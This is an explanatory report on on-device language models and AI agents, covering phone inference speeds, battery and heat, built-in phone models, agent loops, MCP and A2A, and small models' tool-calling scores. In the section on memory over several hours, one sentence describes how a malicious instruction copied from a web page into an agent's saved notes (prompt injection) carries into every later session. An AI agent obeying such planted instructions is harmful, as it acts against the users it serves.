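maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A phone with a memory bandwidth of 60 GB per second could therefore generate at most 60 ÷ 2 = 30 tokens per second with a 2 GB model and a short prompt. With 28,000 tokens in the cache, it would have to read 5.67 GB for each new token, and the maximum would fall to about 11 tokens per second.

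Cai and colleagues' measurements on the Xiaomi 15 fit the formula well. The table gives the ceiling for four models at exactly 4 bits and 60 GB per second, and the measured speeds for 256-token tests. The CPU ran llama.cpp, and the NPU ran Qualcomm's software.

| Model | Weights | Ceiling, tokens/s | Generation on CPU | Generation on NPU | Prompt reading on CPU | Prompt reading on NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
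| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 GB | 97 | 70 | 24 | 386 | 1,748 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.6 GB | 37 | 27 | 11 | 115 | 656 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 1.9 GB | 32 | 22 | 13 | 86 | 1,039 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8 GB | 16 | 13 | 14 | 55 | 1,021 |

The CPU reached about 70% to 85% of the ceiling. The last two models used quantized activations on the NPU, so they processed prompts faster there than the smaller Llama 3B did. Better software could bring generation speed closer to the ceiling, but a large improvement would need faster memory or fewer bytes per token. On the same phone, a mixture-of-experts model with one billion active parameters at 4 bits would have a ceiling of 120 tokens per second.

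Long prompts delay an agent's response because the model has to read them before it can write anything. In the *LFM2 Technical Report*, Qwen3-4B read a 4,000-token prompt at 35 tokens per second on a Galaxy S25's CPU, so the user would wait almost two minutes. A 28,000-token prompt would take more than 13 minutes even if the speed didn't fall further. An NPU that sustained 1,000 tokens per second would read it in about 28 seconds, though Cai and colleagues tested much shorter prompts. Qwen3-4B's writing speed also fell, from 17.2 tokens per second after a 1,000-token prompt to 11.4 after a 4,000-token prompt.

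Speed can decide which model is more useful, because many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. In Artificial Analysis' phone benchmark, Nanbeige4.2-3B tied for the best average score, 63, with up to 16,000 tokens of context. But it runs at 14 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro, so it can write only about 850 tokens in a minute. When Artificial Analysis limited each answer to what the phone could generate in 60 seconds, Nanbeige's score fell to 18 because most of its reasoning was unfinished. The faster LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which had scored 58 without the time limit, came first with 47.

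Laptops with fast memory run models much faster than phones do. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge* reports 20 tokens per second for that model on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, 116 on a laptop-class AMD processor and 228 on an Apple M5 Max.

### Heat, battery and other apps

Most published phone speeds were measured on cool devices. Cai and colleagues cooled each phone's battery below 28°C, turned off background services and saw no slowdown from heat. Artificial Analysis gets its phone times from Liquid AI's laboratory, where the software waits until the device is cool and idle before each measurement, according to Liquid AI's *Pipette at a Glance*. A phone running an agent through twenty steps in a row has no time to cool between them.

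Tummalapalli and colleagues had several devices generate the same long essay 20 times with a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, pausing for only a second between essays. An iPhone 16 Pro started at about 40 tokens per second, slowed to around 25 by the third or fourth essay and ended at 23.7. The whole test used 5% of its battery. A Galaxy S24 Ultra peaked at 12.2 tokens per second, settled near 10 and used 7% of its battery.

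The Samsung could finish the test only after the researchers turned off its screen and had it process prompts in small pieces to prevent overheating. It took about 91 seconds to read a 258-token prompt. Software also contributes a lot to the gap between the two phones. Cai and colleagues ran the same Qwen model on a Xiaomi 14, which has the same Snapdragon chip as the Samsung. The Xiaomi generated 17 tokens per second with MLC-LLM, the program used on the Samsung, and 46 with Alibaba's MNN. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested only one unit of each device, so the drop in speed is better supported than the ranking of the devices.

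Occasional requests use little battery. On a Xiaomi 17, Cai and colleagues measured about 0.33 joules of chip energy for each token that Phi-3.5-mini generated on the CPU. Ten thousand tokens would use 3,300 joules, or about 6% of a 15-watt-hour phone battery, not counting the screen. An agent that wrote that much every hour would noticeably drain the battery. Phones' default settings also waste energy. Running the CPU at a lower speed halved the energy a smaller model used and made it only about 13% slower.

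The laptop with the RTX 4050 chip stayed at about 132 tokens per second throughout the essay test but used 12% of its battery. Tummalapalli and colleagues estimate that continuous use would drain a typical laptop in two to three hours.

A model also has to share the device's processor and memory with other apps. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), a study of the Galaxy S25 Ultra, notes that background activity and heat both change the processor's speed. Memory is a harder limit. When it runs short, a phone's operating system closes background apps. If several apps each loaded their own copy of a model, they would quickly fill a phone with 8 GB of memory, so phone makers have a good reason to supply one model that all apps share.

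### Models that come with phones

Gemma 4 E2B and E4B are Google's open-weight models for phones. The "E" stands for effective parameters. E2B has 5.1 billion parameters in total and E4B has 8 billion, but The Decoder gives their quantized sizes as about 1.3 GB and 2.5 GB, which is less than they would take up at 4 bits per parameter. Many of the parameters not counted as effective are in lookup tables. Each token needs only a few rows from these tables, so software can leave them in storage. E2B needs a phone with 6 GB of memory and E4B needs 8 GB. Google says E2B is three times faster than E4B but recommends E4B for harder tasks. Google's LiteRT-LM software runs the models on Android phones, iPhones and in web browsers, although Google listed NPU support only for Android.

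Gemini Nano is the model Android supplies to apps. Google (2026) said in April that it was available on more than 140 million devices. The new generation, Gemini Nano 4, is based on Gemma 4. It comes in a Fast version built from E2B and a Full version built from E4B, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026). Google claims Gemini Nano 4 is up to four times faster than the previous version and uses up to 60% less battery.

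Few people can use Gemini Nano 4 yet. Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) reported in late August that Google listed seven supported phones, all from the Pixel 11 series or Samsung's latest Galaxy Z foldables. The Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 came with the previous version. A phone with enough memory to run the equivalent Gemma model may still not receive Gemini Nano 4.

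iOS 27 includes two on-device language models that Apple developed with Google. AFM 3 Core is a dense model with three billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, of which it uses between one and four billion at a time. At 4 bits each, 20 billion parameters would take up 10 GB, more than a phone with 12 GB of memory can spare. Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash storage, which also holds apps and photos, and the phone loads only the parts it needs into memory.

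An ordinary mixture-of-experts model requires new experts for every token, and flash storage is too slow to supply them. Apple's model instead chooses a set of experts when it reads the prompt and changes them only occasionally as it writes. Many of its parameters stay in memory for every request, which reduces how much the phone has to load.

Apple's larger on-device model needs 12 GB of memory. MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026) lists three iPhones that can run it: the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone 17 Pro Max. The standard iPhone 17 can't, though most of the other AI features in iOS 27 work on phones as old as the iPhone 15 Pro.

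The same app can therefore get different models on different phones. A developer reported in *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly*, a post on Apple's developer forum, that tool calls behaved differently on an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 17 Pro Max with the same version of iOS. An Apple employee confirmed that the phones used different models and explained how an app can check which one is running. A developer who builds an agent on the built-in model has to test it with both. According to Apple's *What’s new in iOS 27*, the company's programming interface also accepts hosted models, so an app can send a request to a server when the phone's own model isn't good enough.

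### Why data centres use their hardware more fully

A phone normally generates text for one person, so it reads all the active weights to produce one token. A data centre can process requests from many people together, which is called batching. The chip reads a block of weights once and uses it to calculate the next token for every request in the batch, so its arithmetic units spend less time waiting for data from memory.

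Suppose 32 people use the 2 GB model from the earlier example at the same time, each with 1,000 tokens in context. For one person alone, the chip reads 2.13 GB per token. To produce one token for each of the 32, it reads the 2 GB of weights once and 32 separate caches of 0.13 GB, or 6.2 GB in total. That is 0.19 GB per token, about one-eleventh as much. The gain grows with the batch until the chip runs out of memory or reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed.

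Liquid AI reports that LFM2.5-VL-3B generated about 11,000 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. On the Galaxy S26 Ultra, it generated 20. The H100 figure is the total for many requests processed at once, known as batching, so no single user received 11,000 tokens per second. Batching explains only part of the difference, because the H100 also has much faster memory. A data centre can also use its chips for other people's requests when one user stops, while a phone's processor sits idle between its owner's questions. Batching is one reason a hosted model can be cheap per token, although the user has already paid for the phone.

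Long agent prompts reduce this advantage, because users share the weights but usually not the cache. If each of the 32 people had 28,000 tokens in context, the chip would read about 3.7 GB per token, compared with 5.7 GB for one person. The caches would take up 117 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on a standard H100. When many prompts begin with the same instructions and tool descriptions, a provider can store the cache for that opening once and share it among requests.

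## How does an AI agent work?

Agents need long prompts because a model keeps no record of its own between steps. The ordinary code around the model, called the harness, has to resend everything at every step.

### The agent loop

Most agents run some version of this loop:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request

repeat up to 20 times:
    output = model(context)
    call = parse(output)

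    if there is no call:
        show output to the user and stop

    if call fails the checks:
        result = an error message
    else:
        result = run(call)

    context = context + output + result

tell the user that the task is unfinished
```

The model does its work on one line, `output = model(context)`. Ordinary code does the rest.

The harness first assembles the context. It usually adds the date and the user's time zone, because a model has no clock. The model then writes its output, which may contain a tool call.

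Next, the harness looks for a call in the output and separates the tool's name from its arguments. Many models write calls in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Liquid AI's small model LFM2-1.2B-Tool, according to its model card, reads tool descriptions in JSON but writes its calls in the style of Python. A harness therefore needs a parser for the format its model uses.

The harness then checks the call. It may confirm that the tool exists, that no required argument is missing and that the user has approved this kind of action. If the call passes, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context.

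The model can end the task by writing an answer that contains no tool call. The harness can also end it by enforcing a limit on steps, time or money. Without a limit, an agent could repeat the same failed call indefinitely.

### Moving a meeting

Suppose that on Wednesday 18 November 2026, a user in London asks an agent to move tomorrow's budget meeting to 3 pm on Friday and tell the participants. The agent has three tools: `find_events`, `move_event` and `send_message`. Its context includes a description of each one. The description of `move_event` might look like this in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools:

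```json
{
  "name": "move_event",
  "description": "Move a calendar event to a new time",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": {"type": "string"},
      "start": {"type": "string", "description": "New start time"}
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "start"]
  }
}
```

The model receives this text but not the calendar's code, so a vague description invites mistakes. Here, "New start time" doesn't specify a format.

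The model first calls `find_events` for Thursday. The calendar returns the meeting's ID, `evt_204`, and the addresses of two participants. On the second pass through the loop, the model writes:

```json
{
  "name": "move_event",
  "arguments": {
    "event_id": "evt_204",
    "start": "2026-11-20T15:00:00"
  }
}
```

The date and time are right, but the calendar also needs to know the time zone. It returns an error:

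```json
{
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "start needs a UTC offset, such as -05:00"
  }],
  "isError": true
}
```

The harness doesn't correct the call. It adds the error to the context and runs the model again, and the model writes a new call:

```json
{
  "name": "move_event",
  "arguments": {
    "event_id": "evt_204",
    "start": "2026-11-20T15:00:00+00:00"
  }
}
```

This time the calendar moves the meeting. On the fourth pass, the model calls `send_message` with the two addresses from the first result. On the fifth, its output tells the user that the meeting has moved and contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

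The recovery depended on a helpful error message. "Invalid request" would have left the model to guess what was wrong. The Model Context Protocol documentation recommends that the harness pass errors such as a wrongly formatted date to the model so that it can try again. The documentation distinguishes these from faults in the structure of a request, which a model is less likely to be able to fix.

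The request took five passes, so any delay in the model's response would have occurred five times. For this reason, Liquid AI designed LFM2-1.2B-Tool to write tool calls without a long chain of reasoning first.

### Model-directed and code-directed agents

In the example, the model chose which tool to use at each step. A developer could instead fix the order in code:

```
details = model("Extract the meeting and new time", request)
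event = find_events(details.meeting)
if there is not exactly one match: ask the user
move_event(event, details.new_time)
note = model("Write a short note about the change", event)
send_message(event.participants, note)
```

This program has two call sites, fixed points where the code calls a model for one kind of output. Belcak and colleagues point out in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that the code could use a different model at each.

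The fixed program is more predictable. It never tells people about a change before making it, and it can write only to people on the event's list. It calls a model twice for every successful request, so its cost varies little. A developer can test the two calls separately, with sample requests for each.

But the program can't handle a request to move the meeting to Friday unless one participant is away, and to ask her for a time next week if she is, because the developer didn't write that branch. A model-directed agent could check her calendar, then decide whether to move the meeting or message her.

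That flexibility makes the agent harder to test. Three tools allow 81 possible sequences of four calls, even before counting different arguments. In some of them, the agent announces the new time and then fails to move the meeting.

Developers can combine the designs. A fixed program might send unusual requests to a model-directed loop, or the harness might let the model choose every step but require approval before the model sends a message. If a developer can draw the whole task as a flowchart, fixed code is usually the better choice.

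### Constrained decoding

A program that expects JSON can fail if the model leaves out a bracket or adds a friendly sentence. Constrained decoding prevents this by restricting the tokens the model can choose. Before each choice, software works out which tokens could continue a valid output and sets the probability of every other token to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one:

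p′(x) = p(x) ÷ (total probability of all valid tokens)

Suppose `move_event` had another argument, `notify`, that could only be "all" or "none". The model might give "yes" a probability of 0.50, "all" 0.30 and "none" 0.10, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. The software would exclude every word except "all" and "none", then divide their probabilities by their sum, 0.40, to get 0.75 for "all" and 0.25 for "none".

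The output always matches the format, provided the model has enough tokens left to finish it. If the format for `start` had required a UTC offset, the model couldn't have made the mistake in the example. But it could still have written the wrong offset, +01:00, which London uses in summer. The calendar would then have moved the meeting to 2 pm without returning an error message to prompt a correction.

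A model can also choose the wrong tool. If the agent had a `create_event` tool, a valid call to it would add a second meeting on Friday and leave Thursday's in place. Format rules can't prevent this error, but *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* (Ji, 2026) shows developers how to train a small model to choose between similar tools.

A strict format can cause mistakes. If it allows only tool calls, the model can't output a question about which of two budget meetings the user means, so it has to pick one. Developers can avoid this by also allowing questions to the user.

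Belcak and colleagues argue that agents benefit from a small model trained on a single output format, because a general-purpose model may occasionally use the wrong format. Constrained decoding weakens their case, since it lets software enforce the format on a large model too. A small model may still be cheaper, but the developer has to test whether it chooses the right tools and passes them the right arguments.

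### A phone command

FunctionGemma, which Google released in December 2025, has only 270 million parameters. Google's Mobile Actions demonstration uses it to turn phone commands into tool calls without an internet connection. One of Google's examples is "Create a calendar event for 2:30 PM tomorrow for cooking class". The model selects the calendar tool and fills in its arguments, and the app carries out the call.

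According to Google's *FunctionGemma model card*, the 8-bit version for Mobile Actions takes up 288 MB and uses at most 551 MB of memory on a Galaxy S25 Ultra. It reads a 512-token prompt in about 0.3 seconds and writes 126 tokens per second, so it takes a little over half a second to read the prompt and write a 32-token call.

Google expects developers to train FunctionGemma further for their own tools. Training it on examples of phone commands raised its score on the Mobile Actions test from 58% to 85%, so it still got about one command in seven wrong.

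Turning on a flashlight hardly needs an agent loop, although Google describes Mobile Actions as an agent. The model writes one call and doesn't need the result to choose another. To move the budget meeting, it would have to take the event's ID from one result and use it in the next call. In its *FunctionGemma* announcement, Google also proposes a more modest role, in which the model handles common commands on the device and passes complex ones to a larger model such as Gemma 3 27B.

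### Context and memory over several hours

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can use a large hosted model to work on one task for hours. For example, a developer might ask an agent to replace an outdated payment library throughout a company's website. The model uses tool calls to read files, edit them and run tests. A failed test serves the same purpose as the calendar's error message.

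The context grows with each step. If each call and its result add k tokens, the model processes about k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps, because every pass includes the earlier results. With 1,000 tokens per step and 500 steps, the context would reach 500,000 tokens, and the model would process about 125 million in total. Reusing the key-value cache avoids most of the repeated computation, and the MCP documentation recommends that servers list their tools in a consistent order to make this easier.

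To keep the context within its limit, the harness can delete old tool results or ask the model to summarise earlier work and continue from the summary. If the harness cut the context to 10,000 tokens each time it reached 100,000, the total in this example would fall to about 27 million, including the work of writing the summaries.

A summary can leave out something important, such as the developer's instruction not to change the code for refunds or an ID that the agent needs later. Under the current version of MCP, a server that keeps a shopping basket between calls returns an ID, which the model has to include in later calls. If the summary omits the ID, the agent may be unable to find the basket, even though it still exists on the server.

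Only what the harness has saved carries over from one session to the next. Many coding agents keep a file of notes in the project, with details such as how to run the tests, and load it at the start of each session. If the notes are too long to load in full, the harness can search them and add only the relevant parts to the context. Neither method changes the model's parameters. Users can read and correct the notes, but a mistake in them, or a malicious instruction copied from a web page (prompt injection), will affect every session that loads it.

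### Controlling a screen

When a program offers no tools for an agent to call, the harness can send the model a screenshot instead. The model writes a mouse or keyboard action, such as a click at a particular position or some text to type. The harness carries out the action and takes another screenshot for the next pass.

An agent that works through screenshots and clicks can use almost any program a person can, but it's slow. To move a meeting, it might have to open the calendar, select the event, open the editing window, change the date, change the time and save the result. That's six actions instead of one call to `move_event`, and each new screenshot takes up space in the context. The agent can also misclick if a button moves after the screenshot is taken.

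Some harnesses give the model a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen. Hugging Face's *FunctionGemma-270M* page describes a version of the model that an outside developer trained partly for testing phone apps. That version's tap command can name a button, such as `login_button`, so the model doesn't have to locate it. Where a suitable tool exists, calling it is still simpler than using the screen.

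### Groups of agents

An agent can also delegate work to other agents. The coding agent in the earlier example might start a second one to find every file that uses the old payment library. The first agent can treat this as an ordinary tool call. The second agent runs its own loop with its own context window and returns a short list, so the first agent's context doesn't fill up with the contents of every file.

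Microsoft (2026) lists four ways to organise a group of agents. In a sequential group, each agent works on the previous one's output. In a concurrent group, the agents work at the same time. In a handoff, one agent passes control of the task to another. In a group chat, the agents contribute to a shared conversation.

Several agents can finish separate searches faster than one, but each needs its own instructions and uses extra tokens. One agent may also lack information that another has, and two coding agents that edit the same file at once can overwrite each other's changes. Groups of agents therefore work best when a developer can divide the task into mostly independent parts.

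### Standard protocols

Without a shared standard, developers would have to write separate code to connect each agent program to each service. Ten agent programs and 50 services would need up to 500 connections. With a common protocol, developers add support for it once to each program and service, or 60 times in total.

MCP connects an agent to tools. A program called an MCP server makes a service, such as a calendar, available to agents. The harness gets a list of tools from the server and puts their descriptions in the model's context. When the model writes a tool call, the harness sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, which returns a result or an error.

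A small local model can use the same servers as a large hosted one, but the tool descriptions may not fit in its context. At 100 tokens each, 40 descriptions would take up 4,000 tokens, nearly the entire context window of Apple's 2025 on-device model. MCP's maintainers are working on a way for agents to fetch descriptions as they need them.

The current version of MCP is 2026-07-28. In earlier versions, the client and server opened a session before exchanging requests. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, each request now carries the protocol version and information about the client, so any copy of a server can answer it. If a tool needs more information from the user, the server returns the status `input_required`, and the harness repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this feature to ask for confirmation before a query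 deletes data. The maintainers aim to publish the next release on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, which they updated on 16 November.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent delegate a task to another. Suppose the budget meeting needs a room at a conference centre that has its own booking agent. The user's agent first reads the booking agent's Agent Card, a file that describes what that agent can do, how to reach it and how to authenticate. The user's agent then sends the booking agent a message asking for a room for six people at 3 pm on Friday.

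The booking agent creates a task with an ID and reports its status as submitted or working. If it needs the budget, it changes the status to "input required" and waits for a reply. After booking the room, it marks the task as completed and returns the confirmation as an artifact, A2A's term for the product of a task. The booking agent may use MCP to operate the centre's reservation system.

A2A's developers finalised its current version, 1.0, on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* list 1.0.0 as the supported version in a 2 November update. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now oversees both protocols.

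MCP gives the harness a description of each tool and its arguments, whereas A2A keeps the other agent's tools, memory, model and plan hidden. Companies using A2A can cooperate without revealing how their agents work, but the user's agent has to evaluate the booking agent by its messages, its status reports and the confirmation it returns.

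## How well do small models do an agent's work?

On short tests, some small models now choose tools and fill in their arguments about as well as much larger ones. Long tasks are harder for them, because an agent has to get many steps right and one unnoticed mistake can ruin the result. Many of the recent scores come from a company that makes small models.

### The case for small models

In June 2025, Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA published the position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, which reports no experiments of its own. They claim that small models are powerful enough for the language work in agents, better suited to it than large models, and cheaper for the vast majority of calls. They would keep large models for open-ended conversation and general reasoning.

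"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" mainly argues that an agent uses very little of what a large model can do. Long instructions and fixed output formats restrict a general-purpose model to a narrow job, such as extracting the date from an invoice, and a small model trained for that job would be enough. The paper estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning a small model takes a few hours on a graphics chip, so a developer could correct a fault overnight. Agents also produce their own training data, because every call to the model pairs a prompt for one narrow job with a response.

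Belcak and colleagues cite seven families of small models, two of them from NVIDIA, as evidence of what small models can do. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models at commonsense reasoning and code while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calling. Some of the comparisons are with large models that were two years old. This hardly matters for a simple job such as reading a date off an invoice, which doesn't get harder when a better large model comes out, but it matters more for jobs that even the best models often fail.

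The paper also estimates how many large-model calls specialised small models could take over in three open-source agents:

| Agent | What it does | Calls a small model could handle | Work that still favours a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with roles such as architect and engineer | 60% | System design, adaptive planning, debugging |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows | 40% | Multi-step reasoning, long conversations |
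| Cradle | Operates programs through screenshots | 70% | Changing screens, unexpected errors |

These percentages are the authors' judgements about each agent's calls, which they didn't test by replacing any models. The percentages also measure the share of calls, not the share of tasks finished. If MetaGPT's small models wrote all the routine code correctly but its debugging failed, the software still wouldn't work.

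NVIDIA sells chips for both data centres and personal computers, so it can profit whether agents use small or large models. It has a clearer interest in people using more agents. The paper states that its views are the authors' own.

### Objections and replies

According to Belcak and colleagues, the most common objection to using small models in agents is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task, because it understands language more generally. Studies of scaling support this view. Some researchers also think that large models have a "semantic hub", which combines meaning from different languages and kinds of data, and that small models are too small to have one.

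Belcak and colleagues reply that scaling studies usually keep a model's design constant, but small models can use designs that suit their size. A developer can also fine-tune a small model for its task or let it reason for longer, since each token costs less. As for the semantic hub, they argue that agents break complex problems into subtasks so simple that deeper understanding would add little.

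The argument for fine-tuning is convincing for repetitive work. Longer reasoning is less practical on a phone, where a slow model may not finish in time. The argument about simple subtasks holds only if something has already divided the problem well, and dividing it may be the hardest part of the agent's work.

Another objection is cost. A data centre can keep one general-purpose model busy with requests from many customers, while a specialised model may sit idle for much of the day. If a small model costs a tenth as much per request when both models are fully busy, the saving disappears when its chip is busy only a tenth of the time. A company that runs its own models also has to pay for equipment and staff.

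Belcak and colleagues write that "the jury is still out" on this point, although elsewhere they describe small models as "necessarily more economical". They expect small models to benefit from falling set-up costs and better scheduling software, including NVIDIA's own Dynamo. They also acknowledge a "distinct possibility" that large models will keep their lead simply because the industry has already invested so much in them.

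The authors asked for critiques and promised to publish them, but in August 2026 NVIDIA's page for the paper showed none. Later experiments are a better test of the paper's claims.

### Replacing a large model's calls

Belcak and colleagues propose six steps for moving an existing agent from a large model to small ones:

1. The developer records the agent's model calls, except those in direct conversation with the user. The records include prompts, responses and tool calls, in encrypted storage with restricted access.
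2. After collecting roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples, the developer removes personal and confidential information.
3. Software groups similar prompts and actions to find recurring jobs, such as recognising what a user wants or summarising one type of document.
4. For each job, the developer picks one or more candidate models by their abilities, benchmark scores, licence and memory needs.
5. The developer fine-tunes each candidate on the examples for its job, sometimes by distillation from the large model. A method such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, makes this cheaper.
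6. The developer retrains the small models, and the router that chooses between them, as new data comes in.

For an agent that processes invoices, the third step might show that one in three calls extracts dates and amounts. A small model could take over those calls while the large one kept handling disputed bills.

The procedure has no separate step for comparing the small model with the large one before the switch. The records of what the large model did include its mistakes, so a small model could repeat those mistakes and still look successful. Belcak and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that developers could keep only examples from successful workflows. Developers would also need test cases with known answers for each call site, which is the approach *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* takes in a home-automation system.

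### How a benchmark scores a tool call

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a widely used test of tool calling. Inspect Evals' *BFCL* gives an example in which a user has a die with a 60% chance of landing on six and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model receives a description of one function and should write:

```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
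```

BFCL's default method checks a function call without running the function. Software converts the model's output into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and then checks each part, according to the *bfcl guide*. Arguments can come in any order, but their types have to match, according to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026). A call that starts with `p=0.6` would pass, but one that swaps the values of `n` and `k`, or supplies the text "20" where the function needs a whole number, would fail.

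Other items require several calls at once, and some offer no suitable tool, so that the model should make no call. *LoopTool* (2025) reports that version 3 of the benchmark has 3,951 single-turn and 1,000 multi-turn items. For multi-turn items, software runs the calls and checks the state of the simulated system after each turn. For example, it could check that a calendar meeting had moved to the right time, whatever sequence of calls the model used.

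Comparing syntax trees is fast and consistent, but *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) notes criticism that it may miss some of what happens in real use. A call can match the expected answer and still fail because a live service is down or has changed its format.

Version 4 adds web search and memory tasks, which it labels "agentic". EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* gives the formula for the overall score:

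overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × hallucination

Users contributed the live items, and experts wrote the non-live ones. The hallucination part tests whether a model declines to call an unsuitable tool. Only 30% of the score comes from the simplest kind of item. In a small sample run that EvalScope uses to illustrate its output, Qwen-plus scored 85% on both live and non-live calls but only 37.5% on multi-turn tasks and 36% on agentic ones, for an overall score of 52%.

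Hosted models show a similar pattern. Shishir Patil and colleagues found in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025) that the best models did very well on single-turn calls but still had difficulty with memory and long sequences of decisions.

### LFM3 and a model five times its size

In October 2026, Liquid AI reported that LFM3-1.7B scored 71.39 overall on BFCL V4, a test of tool use, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which has more than five times as many parameters, scored 62.83. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, LFM3 scored 63.37 and Qwen scored 80.40. The smaller model was better at using tools but worse at answering questions that depend on knowledge and reasoning, much as Belcak and colleagues would predict.

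LFM3 also beat Qwen on another tool benchmark, ToolSandbox, by 80.36 to 76.41, but lost on MCP-Atlas, by 32.57 to 42.67. Liquid AI trained LFM3 to work inside agent programs such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, so some of its advantage may come from training that Qwen didn't have. A developer who uses one of those programs benefits from that training, but the scores may not predict well how LFM3 would do in an unfamiliar one.

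Test settings can also change a BFCL score by almost as much as LFM3's 8.56-point lead over Qwen. Liquid AI reported a score of 48.25 for Google's Gemma 4 E4B in its LFM3 announcement but 40.0 in its LFM2.5-VL-3B announcement, a difference of 8.25 points.

ASCII.jp's coverage of LFM3 repeats Liquid AI's own scores. The closest outside measurement is of an earlier model. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reports that LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking matched the larger Qwen3-1.7B on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten benchmarks. This supports the claim that Liquid AI's models perform well for their size, but it doesn't confirm LFM3's tool-calling lead over a 9-billion-parameter model.

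Liquid AI, which makes LFM2.5-2.6B, suggests using the model for agents, tool use and data extraction, but advises against it for agentic coding and tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

### Prompts, compression and fine-tuning

Taheri, Naaman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling*, tested small models on single-turn items from BFCL V3. Many models have a native tool-calling mode that puts special markers around tool descriptions and calls. The researchers instead put the tool descriptions in ordinary instructions and had the model write its call as a normal reply. They also used a separate small model for the calls, to keep the main conversation out of its context.

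With this method, Qwen3-4B averaged 86.7% on live items and 94.1% on non-live ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 84.8% and 88.7%, and GPT-5.2 averaged 67.3% and 81.9%. The comparison favours the small model because Taheri and colleagues tested the hosted models only in native mode. In that mode, Qwen3-4B averaged 81.5% and 88.6%, slightly behind Claude on live items and level with it on non-live ones.

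In native mode, all four models did much worse on non-live items when they had one available function than when they had to choose among several. Claude scored 72.6% with one function and 95.5% with several, even though choosing among several is harder. This suggests a mismatch of format more than a failure to understand the request, and Claude too might have done better with ordinary instructions. The study is good evidence that a 4-billion-parameter model can match a hosted model on single calls, but weaker evidence that it's better.

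The method didn't always help. Qwen3-1.7B scored slightly higher on live items in native mode, at 74.6% against 72.8%. Reasoning before answering raised the live score of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 22.9% to 57.7%.

Compression to about 4 bits per parameter affected some models far more than others:

| Model | Non-live accuracy at 16 bits | Accuracy at about 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.9% | 60.4% |
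| Gemma 3 12B | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 74.9% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning | 91.9% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 94.1% | 93.5% |

Taheri and colleagues suggest that reasoning corrects errors from compression. It seemed to protect Qwen3-0.6B, whose score fell from 62.3% to 16.8% without reasoning but only from 76.4% to 69.2% with it. But the 4B version lost less than a point with or without reasoning, so the difference between model families must have another cause. On a phone, the compressed Gemma 3 12B would call tools much less reliably than the full-precision version does.

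None of these experiments tested fine-tuning, which is central to Belcak and colleagues' case. Fine-tuning clearly helped Google's FunctionGemma, which reached 85% on phone commands, but Google's comparison doesn't show how well a large model would handle the same commands.

### How errors add up

An 85% success rate per call may be acceptable for turning on a flashlight, but if a task needs three correct calls in a row, the chance of success falls to about 61%. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

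| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Step at which success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | less than 0.01% | 7 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

When p is close to 1, the number of steps in the last column is roughly 0.69 ÷ (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can manage. A rise from 94% to 97% on a test of single calls extends the 50% point from about 11 steps to about 23. Two models with similar BFCL scores could therefore differ considerably on long tasks.

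Real agents can recover from some errors. If each step succeeds with probability p and an agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes, the chance of an unrepaired error at each step is (1 − p)(1 − r). With 99% success per step and 80% of errors repaired, the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. But an agent has to notice a mistake to repair it, and tools don't always return an error message. Some mistakes, such as sending a message to the wrong person, can't be undone.

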